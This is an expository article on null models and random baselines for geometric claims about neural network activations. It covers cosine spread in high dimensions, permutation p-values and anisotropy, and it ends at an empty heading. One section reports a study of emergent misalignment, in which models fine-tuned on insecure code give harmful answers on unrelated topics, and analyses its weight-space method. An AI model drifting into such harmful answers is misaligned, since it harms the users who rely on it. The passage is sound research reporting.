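# Random baselines and null distributions for geometric claims about neural representations

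## Directions, similarity scores and null distributions

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned by examining the numbers they compute internally. A list of these numbers can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers often describe their findings geometrically. For example, some have reported a direction that represents truthfulness, and others have reported that the days of the week lie on a circle. Each such finding rests on a measurement that produces a number whether or not the structure is there.

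To test whether a result could be due to chance, researchers repeat the measurement many times on material that lacks the structure being claimed, such as random vectors, shuffled labels or an untrained network. They then see where the real result falls among the chance results. The material used for comparison is called a null model or random baseline, and the choice of null model often determines whether the result supports the claim.

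### Activations, layers and directions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Each layer adds an update to the vector, producing a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this sum as a residual stream, a shared space that every layer reads from and adds to. The network converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

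An activation is the vector a network computes for one input, or one token, at one layer. The number of entries is its dimension d, which is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and several thousand in many current models. The residual stream has the same dimension at every layer, so one can compare a vector from layer 6 with one from layer 20, though a given direction may not have the same meaning at both.

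A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space, and researchers often claim that a particular direction represents a concept. A common way to find such a direction starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as an honest and a flattering answer to the same question. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) takes such pairs, subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's, averages the differences, and divides the average by its length.

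To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) each have length 3, since 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and their inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Their cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27 degrees. The vector c = (2, −2, 1) also has length 3, but its inner product with a is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so a and c are orthogonal (at right angles). Doubling any of these vectors changes none of the cosines. Cosines range from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (same direction). The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which for a and b is 64/81, or 79%.

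No single cosine value counts as high in every space. Two random directions in three-dimensional space often have a cosine of 0.1 by chance. In a large model, the same value would be very unusual for random vectors, whose cosines cluster around zero. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and one learned direction in Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba.

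### Five kinds of geometric claim

Most of the geometric claims in the literature take one of these forms:

- Two directions are aligned or orthogonal. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, report that the direction separating two hidden task rules becomes more parallel across settings when a model infers the rule.
- Concepts form a shape, such as months on a circle or kinds of animal at the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon.
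- A unit encodes a concept. The unit may be a neuron or a latent, which is one learned feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary).
- Two models agree. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks come to represent the world alike as they grow.
- A direction controls a behaviour. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model, for instance, less inclined to flatter its user.

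### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis is the statement that the claimed structure is absent, but it must be more precise than that to be testable. For agreement between two models, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, take the null hypothesis to be that the two sets of activations have no relationship beyond each set's own statistics. They run the same inputs through both models and store the activations in two tables, with each input in the same row of both. Then they shuffle the rows of one table, which keeps every activation but breaks the pairing, and recompute the similarity score. Repeating the shuffle gives a distribution of scores for unpaired data.

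That collection approximates the null distribution, which is the distribution of values a statistic takes when the claimed structure is absent but the rest of the analysis is unchanged. So if a researcher searches all pairs of layers and reports the best match, each null draw needs the same search, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore repeats the layer selection after every shuffle in its calibration.

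The empirical p-value locates the observed score in the null distribution. With B null draws,

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose the observed score is 0.30, the researcher makes 99 shuffles, and four of them score 0.30 or more. Then p = 5/100 = 0.05. If none does, p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles.

The added 1 accounts for the observed score, which is just one more draw if the structure is absent. Ties aside, each of the B + 1 scores is then equally likely to be the largest, so the observed score is the largest with probability 1/(B + 1), which is never zero. In *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the same correction amounts to counting the original arrangement as one of the shuffles.

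Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that if analysts use the plain proportion of null scores that reach the observed one as the p-value, the false alarm rate at a threshold α is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of null draws and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.01, the rate is 2/101, almost double the threshold. In their example from genetics, which has 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differed between the groups. Those p-values would stay at zero after any correction for the number of tests. The same problem arises when researchers test every neuron in a large network.

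The number of null draws limits how small a p-value a test can produce, so a test with too few draws can be impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues compared one steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) with three families of null directions, and required significance at 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. Their correction multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three. Their first screen used 100 draws, so the smallest corrected p-value it could produce was 3/101, or about 0.03, and no vector could have passed. They then raised the number of draws to 320, which lowered the minimum to 3/321, just under 0.01.

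A shuffle test assumes exchangeability, meaning that rearranging the data would not change its joint distribution under the null hypothesis. For example, tokens from the same document tend to resemble one another, so shuffling them individually produces a null distribution that is too narrow and p-values that are too small.

### A significant effect and a large one

A small p-value means that a score this high would be rare under the null model, but it does not measure how strong the effect is. Crosse, Foxe and Molholm (2024) make this point about the output of *PERMUTOOLS*, their software package for permutation tests, which reports effect sizes alongside p-values.

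In high-dimensional spaces, two directions can be significantly aligned and still be nearly orthogonal. In the layer of Qwen3-14B that Luo and colleagues studied, cosines between random directions and the steering vector have a standard deviation of 0.014. A direction with a cosine of 0.05 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and would probably exceed all 320 random draws, yet only 0.25% of its squared length would lie along the steering vector.

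For this reason, Gröger and colleagues report a calibrated score next to the p-value to measure the size of the similarity. They find a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed, set every similarity below it to 0, and rescale the rest so that the threshold maps to 0 and perfect agreement still scores 1.

Whether a result counts as large also depends on the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a label off the activations, to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer the probe beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then trained the same probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. Both comparisons are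 correct. The comparison with guessing tests whether the activations carry sentiment at all, and the comparison with the random copies tests whether training put it there.

### Families of null models

The simplest null uses isotropic directions, which are spread evenly over d-dimensional space. To get one, a researcher draws d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the vector by its length. Luo and colleagues describe this family as preserving "nothing but scale". Real activations are far from evenly spread because they share a mean and vary mostly along a few directions. A covariance-matched null accounts for this by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

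Replacing an isotropic baseline with a covariance-matched one can reverse a conclusion. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it disturbed the model's predictions far more than an isotropic step of the same length, and researchers interpreted this as a pathology of the autoencoders. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with steps along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors. These steps generally disturbed predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, though the match varied by layer, so the isotropic steps had been too mild a comparison. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that an isotropic push might do more damage because it moves activations where they never normally go, and adds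 a control with 20 other directions from the same autoencoder's dictionary.

Permutation nulls keep the real activations and shuffle labels or pairings. What to shuffle depends on the claim. Zeng and Wang shuffle the labels when they test whether a classifier can decode a variable from the activations. To test whether directions are parallel across eight task conditions, they instead shuffle the activations' coordinates separately for each condition. This keeps the statistics of individual coordinates and breaks any direction the conditions share. It also scrambles the uneven spread the conditions share, so a score could beat this null without the abstract structure Zeng and Wang are looking for.

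A null can also preserve too much of the structure it is meant to remove. One family of nulls in *SteerCheck* randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference and then recomputes the steering vector. A quarter of the resulting directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the vector being tested.

A random basis replaces the network's neuron axes with randomly rotated ones. Rotation preserves all distances and cosines, so this null is useless for testing whether vectors align with each other. It is suited to claims about single neurons, because if random axes look as meaningful as neurons, the neurons have no special status.

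A randomly initialised network has the real architecture but untrained weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder versions, such as a network with one block of layers reset or a half-trained copy.

| Null family | What it preserves | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Dimension and vector length | The mean, the uneven spread and all learned structure | Would any direction in a space of this size do as well? |
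| Covariance-matched | Mean and covariance of the real activations | Clusters, concepts and any finer structure | Does the result go beyond the overall spread of the activations? |
| Permuted | The activations and the labels themselves | The link between them | Does it matter which label or input goes with which activation? |
| Random basis | All distances and angles between activations | The identity of individual neurons or units | Are the network's own axes special? |
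| Random network | Architecture and inputs | Whatever training put into the weights | Did training produce the structure? |

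## How random vectors behave in high dimensions

A researcher can derive the isotropic null for cosines analytically. The distribution of the cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector depends only on the dimension d and narrows as d grows.

### The spread of a random cosine

Let v be a fixed unit vector, such as a direction learned from data, and let u be an isotropic direction, made by rescaling a vector of d standard normal draws to length 1. The probability density of the normal vector depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely, and rotating the space doesn't change the distribution of u. Rotation also preserves the cosine between u and v, so we can assume that v points along the first axis, as *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014) does in its analysis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u.

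Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ averages zero. Its spread follows from the length of u, which is 1:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

No coordinate differs from any other, so all d squares have the same expected value, and they add up to 1. Hence

E[cos²] = 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

Only one of the two vectors has to be random. The cosine also has variance 1/d if v is a fixed unit vector and u is a random sign vector, whose entries are independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The cosine is then a sum of independent terms ±vᵢ/√d, and its variance is (v₁² + … + v_d²)/d = 1/d.

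| Dimension d | A model of this width | 1/√d | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations | Chance that a random direction scores beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.036 | 2.8 | 1 in 180 |
| 2,304 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.021 | 4.8 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 0.016 | 6.4 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B | 0.014 | 7.2 | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

The last row matches the standard deviation that Luo and colleagues measured in Qwen3-14B. The middle 90% of their random cosines ran from −0.022 to 0.024, where the theory gives ±0.023.

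The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions has an expected value of 0 and an average absolute value of about 0.8/√d. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) instead gives the expected cosine as 1/√d. When two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.1, one accounts for 1% of the other's squared length, and the part left over has length 0.995. The survey describes this as one vector explaining 10% of the other.

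In a model of width 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is strong evidence that two vectors are related, even though they are 84 degrees apart. A cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything, because about 95% of random directions in that model have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031 with any given vector. Unrelated directions could easily have a cosine of 0.01, so finding that value between two concept directions does little to support a claim that the model has arranged related concepts to be orthogonal. These figures assume that random directions are spread evenly over the space. Real activations are not, so chance cosines among them tend to be higher.

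### The exact distribution and a bound on its tails

Written in terms of the normal draws G₁, …, G_d, the squared cosine is

cos² = G₁² / (G₁² + G₂² + … + G_d²)

The squared cosine between two random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions is distributed as one squared normal variable divided by the sum of d of them, including the one in the numerator. It therefore follows a Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution, and the cosine has a density proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2) for z between −1 and 1.

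*SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) uses geometry to derive the density of the cosine z between a random unit vector and a fixed vector v. The unit vectors with cosine z to v form a belt around the sphere, like a circle of latitude. The belt has radius √(1 − z²) and d − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (√(1 − z²))^(d−2). The slope of the surface contributes a further factor of 1/√(1 − z²), so the density is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely and 90% of random pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.1. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere lies close to the equator, where the cosine is zero, whichever vector is the pole. In 768 dimensions, for example, the exponent is 382.5 and the density at 0.1 is 2% of its value at zero.

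The chance that two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine beyond ±t is I(1 − t²; (d−1)/2, 1/2), where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in standard statistics libraries. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, derives this formula but uses a simpler rule that counts a cosine as significant if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. Over 99.7% of random pairs fall within this threshold, which is 0.108 at d = 768. The rule suits a pair chosen in advance, because the best match among thousands of random vectors will often exceed the threshold.

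For rough work there is a bound that needs no special function:

P(|cos| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

The proof takes three steps. The points on the sphere with a cosine of at least t to v form a cap, and the cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball that lies in the cone under it. For t up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred a distance t along v. The smaller ball has (1 − t²)^(d/2) of the full ball's volume, which is at most exp(−dt²/2). The factor of 2 in the bound covers the cap on the opposite side. At d = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the exact chance is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is 18 times the exact chance, but it makes it easy to reason about many vectors at once.

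### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but it can hold far more if their pairwise cosines may differ slightly from zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) puts the number at exp(d). This count supports the paper's superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features almost orthogonal directions.

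The usual proof, as in University of Washington's *521 lecture 7*, draws N random directions in d dimensions and allows cosines up to ε in absolute value. Each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs exceeds this limit with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2), so the probability that at least one pair exceeds it is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), that probability is below 1, so some set of N directions must satisfy the limit.

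For d = 4,096 and tolerance ε = 0.1, the formula exp(dε²/4) guarantees about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of axes. Because the exponent depends on ε², doubling the tolerance to 0.2 raises the count to about 6 × 10¹⁷. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees fewer directions than there are axes until d reaches about 3,200, and only six at d = 768.

Interpretability papers usually credit this count to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which is about distances. Under the lemma, a linear map can take any k points, from a space of any dimension, into n dimensions and change every squared distance by a factor of at most 1 ± δ, provided n is larger than about 8 ln(k)/δ². *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives a result about directions from this by mapping down M orthogonal axes together with the origin. The lengths of the axes and the distances between them barely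 change, and two lengths and a distance determine an inner product, so the inner products stay near zero. Every cosine is at most 2δ/(1 − δ), and M can grow like exp(cδ²n) for some constant c.

This route gives the same exponential form with a much worse constant, because the lemma has to hold for every possible set of points. For a tolerance of 1/3 in 768 dimensions, Luisto gets a guarantee of only 13 directions from the lemma, while the direct argument above guarantees about 1.8 billion. Luisto also finds that at a tolerance of 0.1, it takes around 30,000 dimensions before the lemma guarantees more directions than there are axes, and no model in his survey is that wide. When a paper cites the lemma for a claim about a particular model, the exponential growth still holds, but the number guaranteed for that model may be tiny.

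Directions chosen deliberately can be kept much further apart than either formula suggests. Luisto used an optimiser to push vectors apart and fitted 8,000 of them into 768 dimensions with no pairwise cosine larger than 0.083. The largest number that could fit under that limit is unknown, because this is a form of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions.

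Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated the tolerance ε that trained models use. He computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings (the vectors a model first assigns to its tokens) and set ε to their mean plus two standard deviations. In one large group of models, generally the wider ones, ε was below 0.1. He concludes that trained models pack directions far more efficiently than the lemma predicts, and that larger models tend to have directions closer to orthogonal.

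Both conclusions need some qualification. In a normal distribution, about 2% of pairs lie above the mean plus two standard deviations, whereas the lemma's limit holds for every pair, so the comparison favours the trained models. Random embeddings would have an ε of 2/√d, which is 0.072 at width 768 and 0.022 at width 8,192. Some of the decrease in ε with size would therefore appear even if training did nothing to the embeddings. Guha leaves the cause of the pattern open and lists confounding with model scale as one possibility.

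A model can use many almost orthogonal directions to represent features only if few of those features are active on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that when features are only almost orthogonal, one active feature looks like slight activity in the others. If m random features in d dimensions are active at strength 1, the interference on any other feature's reading has a standard deviation of about √(m/d). With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16.

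### The share of a random vector inside a subspace

Many geometric claims concern a subspace spanned by several directions, such as the plane that holds a circle of months. The relevant null is the share of a random vector's squared length that falls inside it. Rotate the space so that the subspace covers the first k axes. The share is then u₁² + … + u_k², and each term has expectation 1/d, so

expected share = k/d

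The share of a random vector's squared length that lies in a fixed k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space follows a Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2) distribution, with a standard deviation of roughly √(2k)/d when k is small compared with d. For example, a fixed 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space holds 2.4% of the squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points. If a paper reports that such a subspace holds 10% of a direction's squared length, that is about four times the chance level. This comparison requires the researcher to choose the subspace without using the vector under test, because a subspace fitted to a vector will capture more of it.

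The same rule covers two random k-dimensional subspaces. Each basis vector of one has an expected share of k/d inside the other, so their expected average overlap is also k/d. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses this to test whether a model has a general representation of a reckless author. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer text after a prompt describing its writer as dangerously reckless and after one describing the writer as careful, then recorded how the activations differed. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The four resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average. The overlap expected by chance is 4/5,120 = 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times larger.

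Nadaf built subspaces for writing style in the same way, from contrasts such as formal against casual, and they overlapped across domains by 0.801, about 1,000 times chance. An overlap hundreds of times the isotropic null value therefore does not make the reckless-author subspace special. Nadaf's comparison of persona with style is more informative. He combined the domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each, and the two overlapped by 0.182. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.0016, so the two are clearly related, but about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

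### The same rule in weight space

The derivation of 1/√d does not depend on the vectors being activations, so it also applies to a network's weights. Each trained parameter is then one coordinate, and the dimension P can reach billions.

Nadaf applied it to emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. He tested whether the first training step already pushes the model that way. For each of 195 test prompts, he took one misaligned and one aligned answer and computed the margin between them, which is the model's log-probability for the misaligned answer minus its log-probability for the aligned one. The gradient of this margin is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. He then computed the first training step on various datasets. With the common Adam optimiser, that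 step moves almost every weight by the same amount, up or down, so its direction is a sign vector. He measured the cosine between this step and the margin's gradient.

If the step were unrelated to the margin, the cosine would have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√P, by the earlier coin-toss argument. To check this, Nadaf took a random sign vector and found that its cosines with the 195 gradients had a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶. Inverting the formula gives a dimension of 1/(8.56 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰, in line with the number of parameters he trained. *ABID* (2020) similarly uses the spread of cosines to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a dataset.

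| Direction in weight space | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| First step on ordinary harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on the same insecure code, framed as teaching material | 0.0179 |
| Total weight change of three finished misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
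| Random sign vector | 0.0000029 |

Every direction that came from real text lies three to four orders of magnitude above the random one. The random vector's average is about 4.7 standard errors from zero, assuming the 195 prompts are independent. They most likely are not, because their gradients share a common component, and a random vector that happens to align slightly with that component will align with all of them.

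The gap between text and chance shows that training on text does not move the weights in arbitrary directions relative to the margin. It does not show that insecure code pushes a model towards misalignment, because harmless chat has a higher cosine than insecure code, and the mismatched data has a higher one still. The models that became broadly misaligned have the lowest cosines of all the trained directions, but they were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison with code is loose. Nadaf concludes that the level of the cosine carries no information about misalignment, but does not establish what the shared baseline consists of.

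To isolate the effect of intent, he compared the insecure code with its teaching version prompt by prompt, which cancels what the two have in common. The difference in cosine is 0.0014, about 7% of the shared level. It was positive in 69% of the 75 groups of related prompts, and its p-value was the smallest possible with 10,000 permutations. This is much better evidence of an effect of intent than the factor of thousands over the random vector, though the effect is small and comes from a single model.

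Nadaf also considered but rejected measuring the share of a training step that falls inside a k-dimensional subspace taken from a misaligned model. For an unrelated step, the expected share is k/P. The squared length inside the subspace averages k, in units where each weight's change counts as 1, with a standard deviation of only about √(2k). With k = 200 that is 200 ± 20, so a rule requiring twice the chance share would put the threshold ten standard deviations above the mean. Steps computed on similar text also have much in common, which narrows the spread further. A difference of a few percent between two datasets can then look enormous when divided by the standard deviation. A share also cannot be negative, so it could not show that a training step moved the model away from misalignment.

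## Real activations are not spread evenly

The 1/√d rule holds when every direction is equally likely. Activations from trained models violate this assumption because they share a nonzero mean and a few directions dominate. This unevenness, called anisotropy, can raise chance cosines by a factor of ten or more, so anyone who judges real activations by the isotropic null will find alignment almost everywhere.

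### How the mean and the spectrum change chance cosines

Write two independent activations as x = μ + a and y = μ + b, where μ is the mean and the deviations a and b average zero. Their inner product is ‖μ‖² + μ·a + μ·b + a·b, and the last three terms average zero. The squared length of each vector averages ‖μ‖² plus the total variance. Hence

expected cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

Here Σ is the d × d covariance matrix, whose entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the total variance.

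If the mean's squared length equals the total variance, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.5. Real values are often much higher. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, sampled random pairs of activations from 21 language models, at the layer where each model's languages overlap most, and found average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99. At 0.99, the formula implies that the mean's squared length is 99 times the total variance, assuming the vectors have similar lengths.

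Subtracting the mean brings the expected cosine back to about zero, but the spread around zero can still be far wider than 1/√d. It depends on the eigenvalues of Σ, λ₁ to λ_d. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, and the components are perpendicular directions ordered from most variance to least. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum, and in real activations it falls off quickly. Measured along the principal components, the inner product of two centred activations is a sum of d uncorrelated terms with variances λᵢ². Each squared length averages λ₁ + … + λ_d, so

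standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(tr Σ²) / tr Σ = √(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

The spread of the cosines is 1/√d_eff, where d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the effective dimension. When all the eigenvalues are equal, this is 1/√d again. In general, d_eff lies between 1 and the number of directions with nonzero variance. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, replaces the ambient dimension with d_eff in the same kind of overlap calculation. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests estimating d_eff without computing eigenvalues, by taking the reciprocal of the variance of the observed cosines.

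Suppose that in a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten directions each hold 5% of the variance and the other 4,086 split the remaining half equally, at about 0.012% each. The squared shares add up to 10 × 0.05² + 4,086 × 0.000122² ≈ 0.0251, which gives an effective dimension of 40 and a spread of 0.158. For normally distributed activations, the exact spread is closer to 0.15 because the lengths vary from draw to draw.

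Under the isotropic null, cosines have a standard deviation of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.15 is 9.6 standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ random pairs would reach it. Under the covariance-matched null, the same cosine is one standard deviation from zero, and about a third of random pairs have cosines at least that far from zero.

This spread applies when both vectors are random draws. If one of them is a fixed unit vector v, the spread is √(vᵀΣv / tr Σ), which depends on the direction of v. In the example, it is about 0.22 if v lies along one of the ten dominant directions and about 0.011 if v lies in the low-variance tail, which is below the isotropic 0.016. A matched null is therefore stricter than an isotropic one for some vectors and less strict for others, so researchers should run it against the actual vector in the claim.

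Papers define effective dimension differently. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, which gives 1.38 for two directions with variances 1.8 and 0.2, while the ratio above gives 1.22. Even an isotropic distribution yields uneven eigenvalues in a finite sample, as the same paper notes. With 10,000 samples of isotropic data in 4,096 dimensions, random matrix theory puts the measured effective dimension at only about 2,900. A fair reference is a Gaussian sample with the same number of rows and columns, which is what *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* uses.

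### Where the unevenness comes from

Researchers knew anisotropy was a problem before transformers dominated the field. Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that static word vectors, which give each word a single vector, share a large mean and a few dominant directions. Removing both improved results on tasks such as judging word similarity. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that the context-dependent vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, so two randomly chosen words tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they mean. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a handful of coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, and that these are often not the coordinates that matter most to the model's behaviour.

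An early explanation for the uneven spread was that training rarely rewards a model for predicting rare tokens, so it keeps pushing their vectors in a common direction, and the other vectors drift too. Biś and colleagues supported this account in 2021 by showing that subtracting the mean leaves the vectors almost isotropic.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens fully explain anisotropy. They measured average cosines in models that read text as characters or bytes, few of which are rare, and found significant anisotropy in at least one layer of every model. The models that both read and predict characters or bytes had some of the highest levels. Every layer of the speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic, while most convolutional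 networks, which don't use attention, were not.

To look for a cause inside the attention layer, they fed random token embeddings to a single transformer block with untrained weights. They shifted all the embeddings by the same vector and varied its length. The outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. As the shift grew, the attention weights became sharper, meaning that each token attended strongly to a few others. Checkpoints of BERT models showed a similar pattern during training. Within an attention head, the average query and the average key, the two vectors whose inner product sets the attention weight, drifted along the same line in either the same or opposite directions. This made the inner products larger and the attention sharper.

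These results make it plausible that sharp attention encourages anisotropy, but the word "inherent" in the title goes further than the evidence. Two of the vision transformers were nearly isotropic, and the training evidence comes from one model family. A shared shift does not explain every case either. In GPT-2 and some of the speech models, the length of the mean did not correlate significantly with the average cosine across layers, though Godey and colleagues suspect that their statistic is poorly suited to GPT-2. The result from the untrained block is the useful one for building a null, because it shows that a transformer can have a cone before training. A cone alone is therefore not evidence of what a model has learned.

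### A metric that failed

Holmström and colleagues show how anisotropy can reverse the meaning of a measurement. They compared four scores meant to measure how far a multilingual model uses shared representations across languages. One of them, which Shani and Basirat proposed in 2025, projects token activations onto the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits one Gaussian cluster to each language, and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. A high count supposedly means that the languages share a space.

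In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two components accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where this score peaked, whether the model had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of each token. At the layers with high scores, the probes did no better than chance inside the principal subspace, but they were 96% to 99% accurate using only the discarded directions. The activations still distinguished the languages, and the score was high because the projection had removed the directions that separate them.

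The metric also failed in the opposite direction. XGLM, a multilingual model, spreads its variance over thousands of components. Its 4.5-billion-parameter version scored 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B, which trained mostly on English. But when Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned both models on English tasks and tested them in other languages, XGLM averaged 0.55 and OPT averaged 0.41.

The ILO (Interlingual Local Overlap) score held up best. It uses all dimensions and counts how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Its rank correlation with cross-lingual performance was 0.90, and the correlation remained significant when the researchers shuffled performance only among models of the same family (p = 0.014). Subtracting the mean changed ILO by only 0.003 on average. CKA (centered kernel alignment), a widely used score for comparing two sets of representations, had a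 correlation of only 0.14. Holmström and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the shared cone direction, but CKA as usually defined subtracts the mean first, so the few dominant directions are a more likely cause.

Anisotropy did not make the models worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the best cross-lingual performance and the most extreme anisotropy. But anisotropy does cause problems for geometric measurements. If two components hold 98% of the variance, the formula for centred data gives chance cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A few outlying tokens could account for much of that variance, though, and the formula would then describe the typical token poorly.

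### Keeping the cone and shuffling the labels

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used a null that preserves the anisotropy. They told language models that the days of the week follow a scrambled order and tested whether the activations rearranged to match. For each day, they averaged the last-token activations from many prompts into a centroid. They then computed the rank correlation between the centroids' pairwise distances and the days' distances around the new cycle.

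In the raw activations of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the anisotropy nearly hides the effect. The average cosine similarity was 0.986 between days next to each other in the scrambled order and 0.979 between days next to each other in the ordinary order. After centring, the correlation was +0.84 with the scrambled order and −0.04 with the ordinary one.

In their cone-preserving null, David and Fomin keep the real centroids rather than drawing random vectors from a cone. They shuffle which day goes with which centroid and recompute the correlation 2,000 times. Every shuffled score comes from vectors with the same lengths and angles as the real ones, so the cone cannot explain a difference between the real and shuffled correlations. They repeated this for ten scrambled orders and five sets of items, including months and musical notes, in Gemma and in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.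 The real correlation passed the test every time, with p at most 0.008 for sets of seven and below 0.001 for sets of twelve.

The weaker result for seven items comes mostly from symmetry. A cycle of seven looks the same from any of its seven starting points and in either direction, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orderings fit equally well, and the p-value cannot be lower than 14/5,040, or about 0.003. With twelve items, the equivalent orderings are such a small fraction of the total that this limit no longer matters.

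### Keeping the spectrum and randomising its directions

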